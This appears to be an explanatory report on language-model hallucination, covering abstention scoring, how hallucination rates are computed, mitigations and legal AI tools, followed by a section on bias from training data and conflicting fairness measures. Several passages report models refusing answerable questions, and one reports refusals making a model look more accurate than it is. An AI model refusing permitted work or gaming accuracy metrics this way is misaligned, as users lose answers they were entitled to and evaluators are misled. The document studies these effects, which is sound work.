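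Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. If a model assigns its best answer a 60% probability of being correct, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Under ordinary grading, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, the 60% guess would have an expected score of 0.6 points, while abstaining would still earn 0.

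A threshold of 50% makes the penalty 1 point, and a threshold of 90% makes it 9. Ideally the penalty would match the harm of a wrong answer, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general benchmark, since the harm depends on the application and its users. They think even an arbitrary threshold would do, as long as the model is told what it is. A tester could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and see whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

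### Assumptions and objections

The proofs simplify considerably by assuming that the training text has no errors and, for the result about rare facts, that each question has one correct answer which can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be even higher where these assumptions fail. The result about rare facts also assumes that the answers are random and independent of one another, which is roughly true of birthdays but much less true of professional knowledge. For example, a drug's side effects often resemble those of related drugs, so a model may correctly infer some that it has never read about. The count of facts that appear only once in the training text could therefore overstate the model's errors.

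The minimum error rate applies only to calibrated models. Post-training can upset calibration, so the theorem sets no minimum for the chatbots people use. Kalai and colleagues agree, and reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use to most people.

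The argument about grading is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support it only by reasoning about incentives. They did not train two copies of a model under different grading rules to see which one guessed more. They also write that the problem "can only be addressed" by changing how the main benchmarks score, which OpenAI's own results suggest is an overstatement. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini abstained 1% of the time, and its later GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained 52% of the time. OpenAI made that change while most of the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

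The same comparison does show the incentive. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-thinking-mini 22%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore rank o4-mini higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Some leaderboards have begun to change. Artificial Analysis now bases 10% of its main index on accuracy in a knowledge test and 5% on the hallucination rate in the same test.

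The theory also treats every response as correct, wrong or an abstention, so a biography with one false date counts as wrong, just like one that is entirely invented. It doesn't cover questions that are ambiguous because the user left something out. It does apply to models that can search the web, in that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

### What happens inside the model

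Two studies from 2026 examined how models come to answer or abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers measured its strongest tendency to begin an answer and its strongest tendency to begin a phrase such as "I don't know", and compared the two.

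On average, this difference ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some information about whether they could answer. But they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components in the earlier layers push towards an answer, and later ones push towards abstaining but often too weakly to reverse the result. The researchers conclude that this type of hallucination is a failure of control rather than knowledge. That conclusion fits their unanswerable questions better than the example of Kalai's dissertation, where the models presumably lacked the fact. All ten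 models they studied are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's internal confidence affects its decision to abstain from answering. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions and measured four models' confidence in their answers. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the other factors they tested, such as the question's wording and topic.

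To show that confidence affects whether a model abstains, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Adding a pattern taken from questions on which it had been confident made it abstain less often, and adding the reverse pattern made it abstain more often. In a further experiment, they told the models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, and the models used their confidence to do so. This is encouraging for Kalai and colleagues' proposal, which depends on models adjusting to a threshold in the instructions. However, Kumaran and colleagues left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time, so their findings may not hold for the models that most need to abstain.

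Both studies are consistent with the idea that models have a usable signal of their uncertainty but answer too readily anyway. Neither study tested whether benchmark grading caused this.

### The same answers, three different rates

Even when everyone agrees on which answers are wrong, the hallucination rate depends on what one divides by. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly, answered 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. The figures for o4-mini were 24%, 75% and 1%. These results give three possible rates for each model:

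| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| answers given | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of all the questions incorrectly. That is 54% of the questions it answered (26/48) and 33% of the questions it either got wrong or did not answer (26/78). A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these three figures as its hallucination rate.

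Each rate has a different use. An organisation whose questions are like those in the test can use the rate among all questions to estimate how many false answers to expect. The rate among answers given is more useful to a person deciding whether to trust a particular answer. By that measure the newer model's advantage is much smaller, and more than half of its answers to these difficult questions were still wrong. The rate among questions not answered correctly describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer, which is useful for studying guessing but easy to mistake for one of the other two rates.

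For longer outputs, a tester can count either false claims or responses that contain at least one. If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, about a third of its responses with 20 claims will contain an error. In its test of legal work, Artificial Analysis reports the average number of hallucinations per task, and its headline score gives no credit for a task with even one serious hallucination. The average excludes tasks that the model abandoned, so a model that gives up on the hardest cases may look better on it.

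### Why a very accurate model can have a high rate

The most prominent current test of factual hallucination uses the third denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test for Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The current version, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy and has 3,000. Models answer each question once, without tools such as web search.

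Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three results for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The net score is effectively the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses one point, which corresponds to a 50% confidence threshold in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, so a model that is 60% sure should answer.

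Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The best models have improved quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, the top net scores were only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version of the test is harder for most models.

Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have rates of 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, with 8%. Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest rate on the older version of the test, in September 2026, was 1%, for another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%. OpenAI makes the related point that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate how reliable its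 answer would be.

Fable 5.2's rate follows roughly from its other two results. If it got 79% of questions right and its net score was 67, it got about 12% wrong, which is about 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly. Leaving partial answers aside, about 13% of the answers it gave were false, but a reader who saw only "57%" might think more than half were.

The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 10 out of the 40 questions it did not get right, or 25%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. The rate is now 10 out of 20, or 50%, although the model gives the same wrong answers as before and more right ones.

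Something similar happened with an earlier Claude model, though its wrong answers also increased slightly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions on the older version correctly, against 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from about 22% to about 24%, and the net score stayed level. A buyer would have seen a large deterioration when comparing hallucination rates but an improvement when comparing accuracy.

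### What a usable statement includes

In September 2026, OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra twice in about a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the page that the rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while the rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That explanation is reasonable, but a variation of two points is about half of the 4.2% OpenAI reported.

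Readers had little means of judging the figures themselves. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card did not even give the number of test items. With 500 items, a result of 4.2% would have a margin of error of nearly 2 percentage points either way from chance alone. With 5,000, the margin would be about half a point, and a fall to 2% would need an explanation other than chance.

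A usable statement of a hallucination rate therefore includes the task, the denominator (including the number of items), the tools available to the model, the model version and the date. For example, "Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort and without tools, gave wrong answers to about 12% of 3,000 difficult factual questions in Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience v1.1, as published in early December 2026."

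A model's version includes its settings. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 with "default fallback" on. In Fable 5.1, this feature passed requests flagged by Anthropic's safety filters to other Claude models, which wrote about 4% of the output across Artificial Analysis's main set of tests. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* also reports that an average task in that set took 44 minutes at maximum effort, so many organisations will probably use a lower setting. This would make little difference on AA-Omniscience, where accuracy is 78% and 77% at the two settings below maximum, but it takes results for each setting to know that.

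When the task is named, readers can also see where the figure doesn't apply. A law firm that uses Fable 5.2 to summarise its own case files can't use the 12% to estimate how often the summaries will be wrong, because the test measures recall of facts from memory and the firm supplies the text. The firm would need to count unsupported statements in summaries of files like its own.

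## What reduces hallucination, and how much remains?

A law firm that has counted the unsupported statements in its case summaries cannot retrain a commercial model to reduce them, but it can choose which documents to give the model, check the output, let the system decline some questions, or give it a narrower task. Each measure removes some kinds of hallucination and leaves others.

Newer models do not always hallucinate less, so waiting for a better model is not a dependable plan. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models pointed to no real case or to a case with a different name. This rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, in late 2025. Newer models also put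 more citations in each document, so a reader has more to check.

### Retrieval and search

A model working from memory has to guess at facts that were rare or absent in its training data. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds documents that seem relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with their text in the prompt. For example, if a user asks what year a court decided an obscure case, a model without RAG may give a plausible but wrong year, while a system with RAG can look it up.

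Web search helps weaker models most. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on finding and correcting hallucinations in text. Search results improved their performance, but weaker models with search could still do worse than the best models without it. The benefit also depends on whether the search finds good evidence and whether the model uses it.

Search can also add errors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that eight models with search invented 4.8% of the web addresses they cited. Two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7%. Google's agent cited 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, possibly because it could cite only pages it had opened, though outsiders cannot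 confirm that.

### Legal research tools

Law is a good test of retrieval because the sources are written down and vendors have made strong claims. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested those claims in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them publicly before the test, and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database.

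Part of that improvement came from not answering. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer to 62% of the questions, meaning it declined to answer, didn't address the question or cited nothing. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct answers, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the test predates both companies' newer assistants, CoCounsel and Protégé. Independent tests are still scarce, and they measure different things.

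Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three smaller legal products and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 research questions from law firms. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, so the specialist databases gave no clear advantage in accuracy. They did help with sources, where the legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on average. All four products beat the lawyers overall. But Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore overstate how well products on the market perform, and they include neither Westlaw nor Lexis.

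*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI on a hard and narrow task, answering 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. The test used features that the companies sell for fifty-state surveys. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI produced 596 false positives, reporting provisions that did not exist or did not apply, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions that did exist. These omissions are not hallucinations, but a lawyer relying on the survey would still be wrong. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

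The most detailed recent results come from research systems. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested combinations of two search methods and four language models on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code in French. The best combination, GPT-5 with a keyword search, made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% on the civil code. The worst, which used a small Llama model, did so in nearly half. With a search method that matches meaning instead of keywords, GPT-5's rates rose to 36% and 22%. A buyer who asks a vendor only which language model it uses would miss that difference.

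Most of the faulty answers contained a single bad claim. With the keyword search, GPT-5 made about 18 claims in a typical answer on data protection, and on average 1.5% of them were unsupported. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may do better, but when an answer is faulty, the lawyer still usually has to find one bad claim among about 18.

### How a real citation can fail

Magesh and colleagues call an answer "misgrounded" if it cites a real source that does not support it. In one of their examples, Lexis+ AI described a rule on vehicle searches from *Arturo D.* as current law, citing *People v. Lopez*, the real decision that overturned *Arturo D.* In another, Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognising players' property rights in a video game, when the court had only described an announcement by the defendant.

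Search engines make such mistakes easy because they match text. A decision that strikes down a law discusses that law at length, so it looks highly relevant to a question about it. According to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the proceedings and the current status of the source must also be right. A citation can fail on any of these even if every visible detail is accurate.

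These errors are also common in practice. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cited cases that did not support the stated principle. By October 2026, a public tracker had listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of them involved a real authority cited for something it does not support.

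### Checking each claim against a source

The obvious remedy is to check the answer after the model writes it. A checking program splits the answer into separate claims, compares each with the cited document, and flags or deletes any that the document does not support.

Checking claims against their source works well when the checker has the right text and the error is obvious. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave language models 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court, and the best models labelled up to 97% of them correctly. The models caught claims that the opinion contradicted more easily than claims it did not address. Plausible invented citations caused the largest drop in performance.

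Models are much worse at catching citation errors when only a detail is wrong. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested fourteen model configurations on genuine citations in which either the case or only the page number had been changed. The configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. In court opinions, they caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages, because they tended to accept a page on the right topic even if it did not support the point. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the apparent misses may have been defensible.

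A stricter checker catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages and flagged 35% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and flagged 4%. When told to look for support on the cited page itself, the models tended to catch more wrong pages and raise more false alarms.

Checking is slower when the program has to find the source itself. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave GPT-5 tools for searching a case-law database. It caught 84% of the errors and took about 15 steps per excerpt. Its F1 score of 55%, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms, implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were right. About a quarter of the citations in the test were bad. A careful firm's drafts would have a much smaller share of bad citations, so an even larger share of the warnings would be false.

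### Confidence and agreement between samples

Another approach is to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. To identify them, a system can use the probability the model assigned to its answer or ask the model to state its confidence. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' stated confidence did.

The system can also run the same question through the model several times and compare the answers. If the model has learned a fact, the answers should agree, whereas an invented date or name will often change between attempts. This takes several times as much computing per question, and it misses errors that the model makes consistently, such as a common misconception.

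In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) built a gate that decided whether to block an answer by comparing three answers, trying a rephrased question and measuring how much of the answer's wording came from the supplied text. On 50 test items, it cut GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations from 38% to 20% without blocking any answerable questions. But when two supplied sources contradicted each other, the model still hallucinated on seven items out of ten. It consistently followed one source, so its answers looked stable and well supported to the gate.

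In this test, an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient was enough alone to eliminate GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations, but the model also refused to answer one of the ten answerable items. Adding the gate didn't improve that model's results further, but it did help GPT-3.5-turbo, which often ignored the instruction. Because the samples are small and the models are old, the test is better evidence of how the methods fail than of how well they work.

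### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know". In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The first was reinforcement learning that penalized wrong answers but not abstentions, a scoring rule Kalai and colleagues had proposed for benchmarks. The second left the model unchanged and trained another copy as a "selector" to evaluate each answer and either show or withhold it.

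On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the original model answered 79% of the questions even when told how confident it had to be to answer, and 43% of its answers were wrong. The versions trained by reinforcement learning answered 28% to 46% of the questions, and 22% to 31% of their answers were wrong, but repeated training runs gave inconsistent results. The selector did best. It showed answers to 31% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong.

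Out of 100 questions, then, the original model gave about 45 right answers and 34 wrong ones, and the selector let through about 26 right and 4 or 5 wrong. It avoided some 30 errors and gave up 19 correct answers. (The automatic grading was strict and marked some valid answers as wrong, so the true error rates are probably lower.)

The gain did not carry over well to other questions. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, the selector showed answers to fewer than 10% and was wrong on 43% of those. It would have scored higher under the scoring rule by never answering. A deployer who tunes a system to abstain on one type of question therefore needs to test it again on every other type it will be asked.

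Much larger models also answer when they should not. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which includes questions about a simulated computer terminal, GPT-5.5 and o3 did best on questions whose right answer was "cannot determine", but still got about a quarter of them wrong.

### The price of abstention

Demir measured both sides of the trade-off on a legal test. Each of the 5,314 items was a passage from a US court opinion with a gap where the court had stated what a cited case decided. Models had to choose the missing statement, called a holding, from five candidates or answer "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer.

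The models included several "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, was the first of these.

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Answered "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 30% | 26% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41% | 10% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 (decision model) | 57% | 2% |
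| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |

Jev has the best result in the first column of figures, but its overall error rate is close to Gemini's. Jev gave a wrong holding on about 18% of all items, and Gemini on about 19%. When the right holding was on the list, Jev picked a wrong one more often than Gemini did. It also refused about 950 of the 3,644 questions it could have answered, compared with about 150 for Gemini. These 800 extra refusals did little to reduce wrong answers because they were poorly targeted.

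Combining two models worked better. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and otherwise sent the item to a person. On the items held back for this test, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews, in which the right holding had been available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added about 1% to computing costs.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. On these figures, the combination is worthwhile once a wrong citation is about 1.1 times as bad, and in a court filing it is surely far worse than that. If it is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of all items to a person and lets through wrong citations on about 2% or fewer. With that much review, a firm may save little work. Demir used inexpensive models on low reasoning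 settings, so stronger ones may offer a better trade-off.

Refusals can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models recommend software packages that do not exist, which an attacker could create and fill with malicious code. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of responses with an invented package, at 2.15%, but it refused 31.5% of the requests. Of the packages it named, 5.02% were invented, the highest rate of the five models.

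### Restricting the task

A narrower task gives the model fewer chances to invent something. A deployer can narrow the task by telling the model to use only the supplied data, having it choose from a fixed list, or building a tool for one type of question.

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models explore databases and report what they found, with instructions to stay within the data. Most models in its sample reported only what they could have derived from the data. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 4.1% of findings on average could not have been derived from the data, and the figure was 6.2% on hospital records. The measure covered true statements from outside the data, so it gives little indication of how often the models misread the data.

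Afane and colleagues tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped develop, on legal surveys. STARA splits a legal code into provisions, attaches the relevant definitions and cross-references to each, and asks a language model whether the provision meets the user's criteria. It answered 83% of the unemployment insurance questions correctly, about 20 points more than the commercial products. Many of its apparent errors were provisions that government lawyers had missed in the official survey used as the answer key. Correcting for these raised its score to 92%. The researchers did not make the same correction for Westlaw and Lexis, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with their scores.

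Somebody has to build and maintain such a tool, and it is no use for other questions. STARA also uses keyword filters to reduce computation, and these can exclude a relevant provision before it reaches the model.

### Can hallucination ever be removed completely?

Some researchers argue that hallucination cannot be eliminated. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a well-known result that no computable model can match every possible set of true answers on every input. The standard way to prove something like this is to number the possible models, give each one its own yes-or-no question, and imagine a world in which the true answer to each question is the opposite of what its model says. Every model is wrong about something in that world.

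The proof shows that errors exist, but not how often they occur. It would hold for a model that made one mistake in a trillion answers, even if that mistake were on a question nobody would ever ask. The proof also assumes that the model always answers. If model 7 responds "I don't know" to question 7, its response isn't wrong, whichever of the two possible answers is true.

Other arguments rely on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which presents its own impossibility theorem, describes earlier work that reduces a model's detection of its own hallucinations to this problem. Here, too, a system can avoid errors by abstaining. It could run any program for an hour, answer "it stops" if it does, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would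 never be wrong, but it would decline to answer about a program that stops after two hours. Whatever the time limit, some programs would stop only after it had passed.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) proves general theorems about this trade-off. For some collections of yes-or-no questions, every question has a definite answer, but no procedure can sort all the yeses from all the noes. A system can still avoid errors on such a collection, but only by abstaining on some of the questions.

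For a deployer, the practical obstacle is that current models are poor at recognising which questions to decline, as the results from HalluWorld and Demir show. Abstention also cannot help when the system has good reason to be confident and its source is wrong. A mitigation plan therefore needs to state which failures each method leaves:

| Method | Failure reduced | Failure left |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and search | False statements from memory, especially about rare facts | Real sources that do not support the claim; missed or outdated documents; invented links |
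| Checking each claim against a source | Invented citations; claims the source contradicts | Wrong pages and subtle lack of support; false alarms |
| Confidence estimates and repeated samples | Guesses that change from one attempt to the next | Errors the model repeats consistently; one-sided answers when sources conflict |
| Requiring two models to agree | Errors that only one of the models makes | Errors both models make; more items for people to review |
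| Training a model to abstain | Confident guesses on questions like those in training | Refusals of answerable questions; errors on unfamiliar types of question |
| Restricting the task | Material from outside the supplied data or the permitted answers | Misreadings of the data; relevant material that a filter excluded; every question outside the limits |

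## How does bias get in from training data, and how is it described and reduced?

A system can avoid false statements and still serve some people worse than others. For example, a language model might suggest a lower salary for women than for men with the same résumé. Checking the output against a source will not expose the problem, because each suggestion looks reasonable on its own. Evaluators have to compare results across groups, a method called disaggregated evaluation, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed for model cards.

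### How bias gets in

Sometimes the data contains few or no examples of a group. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known demonstration. They tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were about 88% to 94% accurate overall, but they misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up roughly 80% and 86% of two public face collections that developers used as benchmarks, so tests on those collections could easily miss the problem.

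The companies responded quickly. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Microsoft said that it had expanded its training data, among other changes. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The publicity seems to have improved the products named in the first study more than the industry as a whole. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering gender classification.

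Language models have similar gaps. The review *AI biases as asymmetries* notes that text collected from the web over-represents some languages, cultures and points of view, and that the collections are so large that the imbalance is hard to measure.

Collecting more data does not remove bias that comes from the labels. A label is the answer attached to a training example, and it often records a past human decision. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers sent US employers more than 83,000 fictitious job applications. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. A screening model trained on those employers' replies would learn the same preference, and adding more Black applicants to the data would only add more decisions with the same bias.

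Tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend have a related problem. They estimate the probability of a future arrest, according to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the labels exaggerate that group's offending. A developer who tests the tool against the same kind of label will not notice the exaggeration.

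A developer may also have accurate data about the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted medical costs, a proxy easy to get from insurance records. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra care, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The software did not use race as an input. It also predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have found no bias.

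Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 18% to 47%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. At a given score, this version cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84%.

Language models also pick up stereotypes from the way people write. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) explains that a word takes on associations from its neighbours. For example, "cause" is neutral but tends to appear near words such as "damage" and "illness", so it acquires a negative tone. The name of an ethnic group can acquire one in the same way. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which 77 models completed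 sentences that began with words such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had learned only from text, favoured the group they were writing as and disparaged outsiders, as did some of the models with further training.

That further training brings in the preferences of human raters. Anthropic, for example, engages workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, and trains its models on such choices. Raters tend to prefer answers they agree with. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 7,434 Americans for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* and found that people approved more of an answer arguing their own side than of a balanced one. The difference was less than 10% on average, but if most raters held the same view, training on thousands of their choices could push a model towards it.

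Bias can arise even without biased data. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can develop new biases while making a series of decisions. For example, an agent that happens to get good results from the first group it tries may stop trying the others.

### Group measures and why they conflict

Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen 1,000 patients from each of two groups for a disease. The disease affects 30% of the patients in group A and 10% in group B. In both groups, the model flags 80% of patients with the disease (its true-positive rate) and 10% of those without it (its false-positive rate).

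| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 240 | 80 |
| False flags | 70 | 90 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 31% | 17% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 77% | 47% |

The model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but a positive result is correct 77% of the time in group A and 47% in group B. A doctor who treated every flagged patient in group B would treat more healthy people than sick ones.

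Whether this model is biased depends on the measure. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines four common ones:

- Statistical parity: the model flags the same share of each group. Here it does not.
- Error rate balance: the groups have the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate. Here they do.
- Predictive parity: a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group. Here it is not.
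- Calibration: people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. This applies to models that give a score as well as a flag.

An equation connects the second and third measures. If p is the share of a group that has the disease (its base rate) and PPV is the share of flags that are correct, then

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true-positive rate

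To raise group B's PPV to 77% while still catching 80% of its sick patients, the hospital would need a false-positive rate of about 2.6% in group B, roughly a quarter of the rate in group A. As long as the base rates differ, the hospital cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags. A higher threshold for group B would make its flags more reliable, but the model would miss more of the group's sick patients.

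This conflict was behind a long dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova used ProPublica's data to show how both could be right. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. With those rates, a tool whose high-risk scores were equally reliable for both groups, and which identified the same share of reoffenders in each, would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS identified a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white ones, which widened the gap.

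Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that scores can meet three conditions at once only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who go on to reoffend, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not.

The reasoning is short. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If x is the average score of those who reoffend and y is the average score of those who do not, then

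p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, and therefore p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

Unless the model is perfect, if both groups have the same x and the same y, they must also have the same p. For a perfect model, x is 1 and y is 0, so the fraction on the right is 0/0 and puts no limit on p. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

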